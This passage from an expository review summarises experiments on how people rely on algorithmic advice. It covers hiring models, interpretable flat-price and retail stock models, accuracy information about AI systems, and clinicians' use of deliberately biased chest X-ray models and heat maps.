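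The warning did not make participants follow the generic model less than the fair one, but they hardly followed either. Even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% if they had ignored the advice. A warning could therefore have reduced their reliance only slightly. This low reliance also explains why two summaries of the experiment sound so different. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) emphasises that they were just as likely to follow an AI whether or not its makers had programmed it to be fair. Both are accurate, but a reader of the second could easily conclude that the professionals usually followed the AI's advice.

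Even this weak influence changed who got chosen. Participants favoured women over comparable men when choosing without AI, showed no such preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. Most participants relied on the advice too little, since they would have earned more by always following either model. They still followed the generic model enough for its discrimination to affect their choices.

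### Recruiters who could search for themselves

A study of a working recruitment service had more encouraging results. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled over 27 months by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system offered the recruiter a list of 100 candidates. The recruiter could look through the list before searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs, or go straight to the search.

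Kaya and Bogers measured fairness by dividing the rate at which recruiters contacted women in the database by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. When recruiters skipped the AI's list, the ratio was 0.813. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's lists, it would have been 0.699. When recruiters looked at the list and then searched for themselves, it was 0.854, closer to equal than for either the recruiters or the AI alone.

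This last comparison is less reliable than it looks because recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry and how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the two sets of vacancies may have differed. A better comparison uses only the 37,070 vacancies where recruiters looked at the list. In these, they did not simply reproduce the AI's gender balance. The AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, while the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. The ratio was 0.791 among those they contacted from the AI's list and 0.876 among those they found afterwards.

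The ratio also depends on which jobs companies advertise. A month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if recruiters treated male and female electricians alike. The mix of vacancies probably isn't the whole explanation, because women were still under-represented in about 85% of the 87 job categories when Kaya and Bogers compared people within the same category.

Kaya and Bogers credit the improvement to deliberation. When recruiters used the AI's list, the ratio rose from 0.734 among candidates whose summaries they saw to 0.783 among those whose profiles they opened and 0.854 among those they contacted. Closer attention may well have helped, but the study did not measure how long recruiters thought about each candidate, and deciding to contact someone differs from deciding to open a profile in more than the effort required. An experiment that randomly gave recruiters more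 or less time would be stronger evidence.

The recruiters may also not have known they were correcting a bias. Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, birth dates and gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for diversity, consciously or not, though they would have had to guess gender from the rest of the CV. Kaya and Bogers also suggest that the AI may have learned its bias from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. If so, recruiters may have improved on the AI partly because they could no longer see these details.

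### Why the results differ

The most plausible explanation is that recruiters at Jobindex had more information and more freedom to consider people outside the AI's list. On average, they saw about 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted 23 people, and they could abandon the list at any time. Wilson and colleagues' participants had to choose from five résumés, four of them about equally good. If advice only nudges people slightly, it will decide most near-ties but rarely overturn a clear preference. This fits the results across the experiments. Choices shifted by about 41 percentage points when the candidates matched and about 20 when one was somewhat better, and the influence was much weaker in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, where applicants differed in many ways. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments also differ in many other respects. Researchers could test it by varying the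 gap between candidates within a single experiment.

How much attention recruiters pay may matter too. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, and tested this by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and judge the applicants' mathematical ability. Their judgments could be checked against real scores because the data came from an international test of adult skills, according to a description quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*. Big Think reports that recruiters with the higher-quality AI spent less time on each résumé and did worse than those with the lower-quality AI. Kaya and Bogers describe the finding more narrowly, as applying to experienced recruiters. Jobindex's recruiters had reasons to stay alert, since they were responsible for the final list and could see how candidates responded.

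Opacity may not explain the differences. Wilson and colleagues' participants saw no reasons for the advice and followed it closely, while Gaudeul and colleagues' participants saw the model's weights and mostly did not follow its advice. But Gaudeul and colleagues' participants also had money at stake, had stated their own preferences before seeing any advice, and were choosing between applicants who really differed. No group in their experiment received the same grades with the weights hidden, so it cannot show whether seeing the weights made participants more independent.

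## Two experiments that showed or hid how a model works

Researchers can measure the effect of opacity alone by giving two groups the same recommendations and letting only one group see how the model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). The researchers expected people who could see inside a simple model to follow it more closely. A later field experiment compared a readable rule with a much harder-to-read model in the everyday work of employees at a fashion company.

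### The same prices, with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate what flats on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. The workers saw eight facts about each flat, including its floor area, number of bedrooms and bathrooms, and distance from the subway. Most also saw the price predicted by a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed number, called a coefficient, and adds up the results.

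Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, while others had one that used all eight facts. About half of each group saw the coefficients, which in the two-input model were $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. The researchers picked flats on which the two models' rounded predictions agreed, so with one exception everyone who had a model received the same advice. The hidden model was the same short sum as the visible one, so the experiments tested the effect of hiding a model that people could have understood, rather than the effect of giving them one too complex to follow.

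In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten flats, learning the real price each time, and then priced 12 more. For each of the 12, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The simulation error is the gap between their guess and the model's prediction, and it is small for people who understand the model well. The deviation is the gap between their own estimate and the prediction, and it is small for people who follow the model closely. For example, if the model predicts $1.2 million, a participant who guessed it would predict $900,000 and then estimates the price at $1 million has a simulation error of $300,000 and a deviation of $200,000.

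Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula. They had more to read, and eight multiplications are hard to do mentally.

Understanding the model better did not make people follow it more closely. On the ten ordinary flats, those who saw the two-input formula did not differ significantly from those with the hidden eight-input model in how far they deviated from the model's predictions. Those who saw the formula reported more confidence in the predictions, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment on 750 new people, with prices divided by ten to resemble typical US housing. The repeat experiment reproduced the other main results.

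Participants relied on the model too little, even when they could see its formula. On ordinary flats, those with a model made smaller errors than those without one, but larger errors than the model itself.

### Weight of advice

Deviation can't distinguish someone who moved towards the advice from someone who agreed with it all along. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore ran another experiment using weight of advice, the scale on which Logg and colleagues measured how far people adopted advice about a man's weight. It requires an estimate before the advice, *u*₁, and another after it, *u*₂. If the model's prediction is *m*, then

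weight of advice = |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|.

The top of the fraction is how far the person moved, and the bottom is how far they would have had to move to adopt the advice completely. Here are two invented participants:

| | Rosa | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate (*u*₁) | $800,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Model's prediction (*m*) | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Final estimate (*u*₂) | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
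| Deviation | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Weight of advice | 0.5 | 0 |

Rosa moved halfway to the model's price and Sam ignored it, though their deviations are the same. Partial movement like Rosa's is common. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on choosing pension investments, most participants moved toward the AI's recommendation but still gave considerable weight to their first judgement.

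The measure has no value when the first estimate equals the advice, because the formula would then divide by zero. It can also exceed 1. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's research magazine, gives the example of a user who puts an event's probability at 25%, hears 50% from an AI and goes up to 75%. This user's weight of advice is 2, which the magazine treats as trusting the AI too much. The formula also ignores direction, so Rosa would still have scored 0.5 if she had reacted against the advice and lowered her estimate to $600,000.

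In this experiment, 999 people estimated the prices of all 12 flats before they heard that a model existed, then estimated them again with the model's predictions. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between those who saw the two-input formula and those with the hidden eight-input model. Another group saw the hidden model's predictions labelled "Human Expert" and followed them to about the same extent. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the label mattered less than it had in Logg and colleagues' work because participants here saw many predictions in a row.

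The main experiment collected all the first estimates before showing any predictions because of a problem in a pilot. In the pilot, people estimated one flat's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate and moved on to the next flat. Those who saw the two-input formula began to make first estimates that were already close to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned how much a bathroom added to the price. Weight of advice misses this influence because it treats their agreement with the model as independent. Someone who works with a readable rule for months might absorb much of it this way, but the main experiment was designed to prevent this effect and so could not show it.

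### The flat with three bathrooms

The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of how many bedrooms a flat had. It therefore priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same flat with one bathroom, a difference few buyers would pay. The researchers invented such a flat and put it at the end of the test, along with a real flat that had one bedroom and two bathrooms, so that algorithm aversion would not affect the other estimates.

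In the first two experiments, participants who saw the coefficients stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom flat than those who did not, so transparency increased overreliance. For the real flat, participants who saw the coefficients made larger errors about the sale price, but they did not differ significantly from those who did not see them in how far they deviated from the model. People who had no model priced this flat better than people who had one.

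As in Skitka's flight task, participants could have caught the error without seeing how the model worked, because the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms were on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two reasons why showing the coefficients might have made the error harder to correct. One was information overload, since so many numbers on the screen may have kept people from noticing that the flat was odd. The other was anchoring, the tendency of an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. Participants had just guessed what the model would predict, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. Those who knew the formula guessed accurately, which on this flat meant guessing high. The others seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed lower and had a lower anchor.

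Both explanations fit the experiment in which people priced the flats before seeing the model. Seeing the coefficients did not make them significantly worse at correcting the model's price for either unusual flat. They had already looked at each flat without the distraction of a formula, and the number on their screen was their own first estimate.

The last experiment, with 800 people, distinguished between the two explanations. Participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, so they could not anchor on their own guesses. For the unusual flats, half of them also saw a message in red that pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and asked them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the coefficients again stayed closer to the inflated prices, so anchoring could not be the whole explanation. With the message, people moved further from the model's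 price whether or not they saw the coefficients, and the difference between those two groups was no longer significant. For the three-bathroom flat from the earlier experiments, the difference was almost exactly zero.

This supports the overload account but does not prove it, since the researchers did not record what people looked at. People may instead have noticed the three bathrooms, read that each was worth $350,000 and concluded that the high price made sense. The red message drew attention to the layout, but it also hinted that the price needed a second look, and that hint could have changed their minds. Under either explanation, a short warning about the case helped participants more than the model's complete formula did.

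The formula did help the researchers. They saw the large coefficient for bathrooms, worked out which flats the model would overprice, and designed one. They note that this would have been harder with a black box. But they were looking for weaknesses in the whole model, while participants were pricing individual flats. The results are therefore evidence against showing coefficients to the person making each decision, but not against showing them to whoever tests the model beforehand.

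The participants were also not estate agents, and their fee did not depend on their accuracy. Both models were linear and covered a single neighbourhood. People who saw the two-input formula could also see six facts it did not use, and some may have thought it too crude to follow. They might have thought differently if told that those facts would barely have improved its accuracy.

### Stocking Tapestry's shops

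DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, studied professionals whose decisions had real consequences. They were allocators at Tapestry, which then owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, according to Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article from MIT's business school. Allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. Sending too few loses sales when the shop runs out, and sending too many leaves it with goods that could have sold elsewhere.

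For half of the decisions, allocators received a recommendation from a readable rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could overrule either recommendation.

When the allocators felt very uncertain about a decision, they accepted more recommendations from the machine-learning model than from the readable rule and performed better with the model, although DeStefano and colleagues say the two algorithms performed similarly. Brown reports that overruling the readable rule led to more empty shelves, fewer items sold and lower revenue.

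DeStefano and colleagues then looked for an explanation in 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the allocation decisions. They propose two mechanisms and call the first overconfident troubleshooting. When the readable rule produced a surprising number, allocators looked for the cause, made up a story to explain it and changed the number accordingly, because they believed they understood the process better than they did.

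An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the rule weights the last three weeks of sales at 20%, 30% and 50%, with the latest week counting most. If a shop sold 10, 10 and then 20 handbags, the rule recommends sending 2 + 3 + 10 = 15. The allocator sees that the last week raised the number, remembers hearing about a customer who bought several bags as presents, and sends 10. This may be a good correction, but an allocator who knows a shop well can find a similar explanation for almost any week, and will tend to look for one only when the recommendation seems wrong. With the machine-learning model, the allocator can't trace the recommendation to a single week.

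The second mechanism is social proof, the tendency to take guidance from other people when unsure. Allocators could not check the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test it. Lee and See would call this trust without access to process. It can be reasonable, because a colleague who has tested a model on the same shops may know more about its reliability than an allocator could learn by inspecting it.

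The involvement of colleagues also makes it hard to attribute the result to opacity. The two algorithms differed in their data, their complexity and who had tested them, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al. changed only what people saw of the model. An allocator who knew that the rule used only the last three weeks of data had a legitimate reason to adjust it before a holiday. Such adjustments evidently did not improve results overall, but allocators made them as much because of the rule's limited data as because they could read the rule. The interviews came after the experiment, so they suggested the two mechanisms rather than testing them. A cleaner experiment would show the rule to some allocators and hide it from others, and would separately vary whether they heard that colleagues had tested it.

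Managers in fashion retail often overrule algorithms, and they aren't always wrong to do so. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, examines a system that recommended clearance prices to managers at Zara. IESE, the Spanish business school where Sáez de Tejada Cuenca works, reports that managers who followed the system in a pilot raised clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced it worldwide, managers sometimes ignored it more than half the time. In two field experiments on pricing, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers' interventions could reduce profits but varied widely in quality, and that the harmful ones were partly predictable. A company could therefore try to block only the overrides most likely to do damage, an option that comparing average acceptance rates would not reveal.

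People relied too little on the readable algorithm at Tapestry and too much on the visible formula for the three-bathroom flat. The difference may be due to what each group already knew. The allocators knew about shops and products, and could apply that knowledge to a rule they could read. The Mechanical Turk workers knew little about Manhattan property, so they had little basis for questioning a precise-looking formula. If this is right, experts and novices should react in opposite ways to the same visible model, but neither team tested this.

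### Seeing the model and choosing to use it

More recent experiments have also found that people hardly use a model more when they can see how it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, the time and the type of day. All of them learned that a model was available and that its forecasts were off by 80 bikes on average. About half also saw graphs of how each input raised or lowered the model's forecast. The model added up these separate effects, so the graphs showed how it actually worked, rather than a post-hoc explanation. Participants could earn up to £5 extra for accuracy.

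Before making any forecasts, 180 of the participants had to choose between using the model throughout and working without it. Of those who had seen the graphs, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not. The difference was not significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from a fall of about 11 percentage points in the share choosing the model to a rise of about 18.

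Letting participants adjust the model's forecasts made a clearer difference. Of those who could change the forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its forecasts unchanged. This replicated an earlier finding by Dietvorst and colleagues. Another 100 people did not have to make this choice, because they could see the model's forecasts and change them as much as they liked.

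| What participants could do with the forecast | Average error with graphs | Average error without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Accept it unchanged or do without it | 121.6 bikes | 137.0 bikes |
| Adjust it by up to 50 bikes or do without it | 105.8 bikes | 113.4 bikes |
| Adjust it freely | 96.6 bikes | 102.7 bikes |

People who had seen the graphs did slightly better in all three groups, though again not significantly. They may have learned something about bicycle rentals from the graphs, as people in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' pilot seem to have learned about bathrooms from the visible formula. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect that small. They also note that people saw the graphs only once, before they knew they would have a choice to make, and may not have studied them. The experiment gives good reason to doubt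 that transparency has a large effect on use, but it doesn't show that there is no effect.

Transparency can also reduce trust. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes one by Schmidt and colleagues in which people classified film reviews with a model's help. Highlighting keywords or displaying the model's confidence could make people trust it less when its logic looked strange to a human. This is useful if the strange logic reflects a fault, but harmful if it reflects a pattern that works and that people would not have thought of.

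Irlenbusch also describes an experiment by Dargnies and colleagues on delegating hiring decisions to an algorithm. Explaining how the algorithm weighted applicants' characteristics did not make managers more likely to accept it. The managers overestimated their own skill at recruiting, and feedback about their errors led them to delegate more.

But some evidence favours letting people question a system. Irlenbusch cites a study of loan evaluation by Wang and colleagues in which people improved on the algorithm by correcting its bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information and could question the advice. Tapestry's allocators were trying to do something similar. The difference may be that the loan evaluators had information relevant to the algorithm's mistakes, whereas the allocators often had only a plausible story.

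### Explanations that people want and explanations that they skip

The effect of an explanation on trust may depend on whether the user has a reason to want one. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people answered questions on an invented dating site. They were told that the site normally produced five "Top Picks". Some then got five, while others got two or ten, with a message that this differed from the usual number. Participants could ask for more information about their results, and they rated their trust in the system.

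People who got the five matches they were promised trusted the system without needing an explanation. For those who got ten, a simple explanation increased trust. Those who got only two needed a more detailed one. The people who got extra matches were also curious about them, although the researchers had expected them to take the matches at face value.

In the dating experiment, opacity lowered trust only when something unexpected had happened. Most of the other experiments gave people a steady stream of ordinary predictions, which might be one reason hiding the workings mattered so little in them. However, the dating experiment measured trust, not reliance, and nobody could say whether five matches were better than two. The dating site was also fake. If an explanation makes people trust the site more without helping them judge whether its matches are good, Jacovi and colleagues would call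 the extra trust unwarranted.

People may avoid an explanation of an AI system's decision when they have a financial reason to do so. Recruiting News Network describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. An AI system rated some borrowers as riskier than others. Participants often chose not to find out why, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had affected the rating. They skipped it most often when their bonuses depended on repayment.

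A lender paid only for repayment gains little from learning that an accurate rating is discriminatory, and might then face an awkward choice. The system stayed opaque to these lenders because they preferred not to see how it worked. A company that publishes explanations and assumes its staff will read them could easily miss this. So could a researcher who compares people with and without access to an explanation but doesn't check who opened it.

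### Showing how often a system is right

Users can also learn how well a system performs without learning how it works, and this may be more useful for deciding how much weight to give its advice. Suppose someone looks at a photograph and thinks there is a 50% chance that the person in it is over 21. An AI system then classifies the person as over 21. If it gives this answer for 80% of people who are over 21 and 20% of those who are not, the answer is four times as likely when it is true as when it is false. This number, called the likelihood ratio, should raise the user's estimate to 80%. If the figures are 60% and 40%, the ratio is only 1.5 and the estimate should rise to 60%.

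A user who doesn't know the figures can't tell which estimate is right. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) addresses this problem with an experiment in which people judged from images whether someone was over 21 and received an AI recommendation. (DGP stands for data-generating process, meaning whatever produces the advice.) The paper concludes that people who get a verbal recommendation from an opaque algorithm may not treat it as evidence of a known strength, and that AI advice may sometimes reinforce what they already believed. Testing the system on people of known age would provide the missing figures, and a user could make good use of them without seeing inside the system.

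*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) varied this kind of information directly. Its 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time, and bad ones, the "lemons" of the title, only about 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

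Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score from a test. Every good system scored high, but so did a third of the bad ones. When three of the ten systems were bad, participants could use the score to narrow the choice to eight, of which seven were good. Those who saw the score handed over decisions about as often as those who did not, but they picked better systems and got roughly one more answer right in every ten. When nine of the ten were bad, the score left four candidates, only one of them good, and seeing it made no significant difference to how well people did.

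A smaller group of 30 people faced the market with nine bad systems but also saw the quality of each system's training data, which was enough to identify the good one with certainty. They delegated 57.7% of their decisions, while people with less information in the same market delegated about a third. So opacity did lower use, and this was reasonable because a system picked at random from that market would be right less than a quarter of the time. People who could not identify the good system should have delegated nothing.

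*Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?* reports two field experiments suggesting that managers ordered stock better when they received information about an algorithm's performance, whether favourable or unfavourable. At Tapestry, by contrast, access to the readable rule's reasoning went with worse stock decisions. A performance record helps managers judge how far to trust the recommendation, and it is harder to use than the rule's reasoning to argue that a particular week's number is wrong.

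Even with complete information about performance, Erlei and colleagues' participants relied too little on the good system. They could have been right about 90% of the time by always using it, yet they made more than 40% of the decisions themselves. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. Bohlen and colleagues' results make the wish for control a plausible one. Erlei and colleagues' participants had to hand a decision over completely or make it alone, and more of them might have used the system if they could have adjusted its answer.

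## Clinicians given a biased diagnostic model, with and without explanations

Doctors who use a neural network to interpret X-rays can't read the model's whole formula, as the people who priced flats could. Developers usually offer a post-hoc explanation instead, often a heat map (also called a saliency map). This is a coloured overlay that marks the parts of the image that contributed most to the output. Developers hope that a doctor who sees the colour in the wrong place will doubt the prediction.

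### How a heat map is made

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) sets out the mathematics of Grad-CAM, a common method for making heat maps. One of the paper's networks turns an X-ray into a coarse grid of 10 by 10 squares and gives each square 1,024 numbers, each measuring how strongly a certain visual pattern is present there. To score the X-ray for pneumonia, the network averages each pattern's strength over the whole grid, multiplies the average by a weight it learned in training, and adds up the results. To make the heat map, the software multiplies the pattern strengths by the same weights and adds up the results separately for each square.

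Here is an invented network with only four squares and two patterns:

| Square | Pattern A (weight 2) | Pattern B (weight −1) | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upper right | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Lower left | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Lower right | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pneumonia score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which is also the average of the four contributions. (A real network adds a constant.) Grad-CAM sets the negative contributions to zero, stretches the grid over the X-ray and colours it, so the doctor sees a bright patch at the upper right.

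The patch shows where the model found support for pneumonia. It doesn't identify pattern A, which could be cloudy lung tissue or the edge of a rib, and it leaves out the evidence against pneumonia in the lower squares. The map can't serve as a second opinion because, as Chapagai and colleagues point out, it is a rearrangement of the score, so a model that is confidently wrong will also produce a bright map.

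### Nine patients and a model that predicted age

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians catch a model's errors. In an online survey, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. For each patient, they saw the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

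According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, participants diagnosed two of the nine patients without help, six with AI predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions, while the other 231 saw the predictions alone.

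The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which the researchers trained to predict age but presented to participants as a predictor of pneumonia. It rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted bones, whose density changes with age, instead of the lungs.

Without AI, participants got 73.0% of their diagnoses right. The table shows how much the models changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

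| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps did about 2.3 points better than those who did not. This difference was not statistically significant, and its interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, allows for heat maps undoing almost two-thirds of the damage or adding to it. The experiment shows that these heat maps were not a full remedy, but it doesn't rule out a useful partial one. The University of Michigan's statement that clinicians "aren't able to catch" bad advice even with an explanation therefore goes too far. Both differences between people with and without heat maps favored heat maps. For the three-bathroom flat, by contrast, seeing the formula made people follow the bad prediction more closely.

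The estimates can also be used to calculate roughly how common biased predictions could be before they cancel out the model's benefit. If a share *q* of patients get biased predictions and the rest get standard ones, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is 2.9(1 − *q*) − 11.3*q* points, which is positive only if *q* is below about 20%. With heat maps, the limit is about 33%. Both figures are very uncertain, but they show how a tool that usually helps can still lower accuracy overall.

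More surprisingly, clinicians followed the biased model even when the heat map highlighted bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had meant these maps to be obviously wrong, and had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions. The accuracy figures aren't enough to tell why participants kept following the model. Some may not have looked at the maps. Others may have assumed that heat maps are always a bit imprecise, or that the model had found something in the bones that they didn't know about. The participants also weren't radiologists, and according to The Hospitalist, the researchers cautioned that other clinicians might have understood the maps better.

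Most of the lost accuracy came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have. Participants could have avoided these errors without knowing how the model worked, because they had the rest of the patient's record, just as Skitka's students had the gauges. But they couldn't tell from one 85-year-old's record that the model treated everyone over 80 as a likely pneumonia case. The heat map gave some clue to this bias, which recruiters using Amazon's tool would not have had from a list of five names.

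In an editorial published with the experiment, Rohan Khera of Yale University and colleagues expected time pressure in real hospitals to make such errors worse, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That seems likely, though clinicians also have more reason to be careful with a real patient than with a survey.

### Errors with a normal-looking map

A heat map can show unusually easily that a model estimates age from bones, but ordinary errors may leave no such trace. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks on X-rays from one US hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, on up to 12 findings per X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, so a way to identify them would have been very useful.

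For the network described above, the researchers measured how strongly each heat map concentrated on the chest. When a correct finding and a false alarm from the original hospital were paired at random, the correct finding had the more concentrated map only 48% of the time, no better than chance. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding 65% of the time. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the reported findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps cut it to 50.3%. At the original hospital, choosing by heat map left a slightly higher share of false alarms than keeping every finding.

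The maps were also inaccurate about location. On 520 findings from Stanford, 57.5% of the maps' brightest points fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined, compared with 88.8% of the points that other radiologists marked.

No doctors read the maps in this test, which reduced each map to a single number. The number also counts most of the ribs and spine as part of the chest, so it could miss a model like Jabbour's that a doctor might catch. Even so, the test is good evidence that a heat map highlighting the right area is no reason to believe a prediction. A false alarm often comes from something in the lungs that resembles disease, and a heat map will highlight it as accurately as it would a real tumour.

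### Radiologists who disagreed with their tools

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) studied radiologists who used AI tools every day, unlike survey participants, who see a model for only a few minutes. The researchers spent ten months and more than 500 hours in three departments of a large US teaching hospital, where they watched 40 radiologists make over 1,000 diagnoses. In each department, radiologists formed their own view before clicking to see the tool's result. None of the tools provided explanations, and each tool's results differed from the radiologists' views in most of the cases the researchers observed.

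Radiologists check for lung cancer by searching CT scans, which show the chest in thin slices, for small growths called nodules. Their tool circled suspected nodules, often in places they had passed over. They went back to each circled spot, zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and compared older scans. When the tool circled three extra places for one radiologist, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. Another rejected two circled spots after recognising them as normal parts of bones. When the tool failed to load one afternoon, a third repeatedly messaged and phoned the technician before reluctantly finishing without it.

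The breast radiologists mostly dismissed their tool. It also marked suspicious places, but they often saw no difference between the tissue it marked and the tissue it didn't mark. They evaluated over 100 patients a day, spent under three minutes on each, and had learned over several years to expect many false alarms. They glanced at the marks and moved on, and one said of the tool's result, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it".

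In the third department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook, one for each year of age. Their tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, and they could not work out how it arrived at such precise figures. When it disagreed with them, they looked at the same X-ray and textbook again and rarely changed their minds. Published tests had found that the tool matched radiologists' verdicts of normal or abnormal in over 95% of cases.

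Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the lung group differed because the tool helped with something they found hard, they had time to investigate, and CT scans gave them plenty of information to investigate with. All three tools were about equally opaque, so opacity can't explain why only one group made a tool part of its judgement. The lung radiologists never learned why the tool had circled a spot, but they could check the spot themselves on the scan, and did. Radiologists could also check the breast tool's marks, but they didn't have time, and checking seldom seemed worthwhile.

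Opacity did matter for the bone-age tool. Two radiologists wondered aloud whether it was using the wrist bones, because they would trust its answer less if it was. A heat map might have shown them. Lebovitz and colleagues found in published material that the algorithm could produce one, but the hospital had not installed that feature. The two radiologists already had a view on which bones mattered, so they could have made better use of a heat map than most of the clinicians in the JAMA experiment.

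The field study doesn't show which group made better diagnoses. The researchers lacked long-term health outcomes, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists were ignoring good advice or sensibly saving time. They also argue that people who don't engage with a tool either accept or ignore its results blindly, and that this comes close to automation. But nearly everyone they observed not engaging with the tool was ignoring it, which is closer to having no AI.

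In the JAMA experiment, by contrast, clinicians followed the model too much. The radiologists had the advantages of committing to an answer first, interpreting images for a living and knowing from experience that the tools raised false alarms. They also felt responsible for the result. One asked how anybody could trust the machine that much when "you're still responsible".

### Whether better explanations would do more

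One reply to the JAMA result is that heat maps are a poor kind of explanation. Some who accept this would give doctors an interpretable model instead. Others would replace the heat map with a written report, similar past cases or a counterfactual image, which is a version of the scan altered so that the model's answer changes.

The evidence that heat maps add little is fairly consistent. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons had little room to improve once they had the prediction, so for judging what heat maps do when the model is wrong, this is weaker evidence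 than the JAMA experiment.

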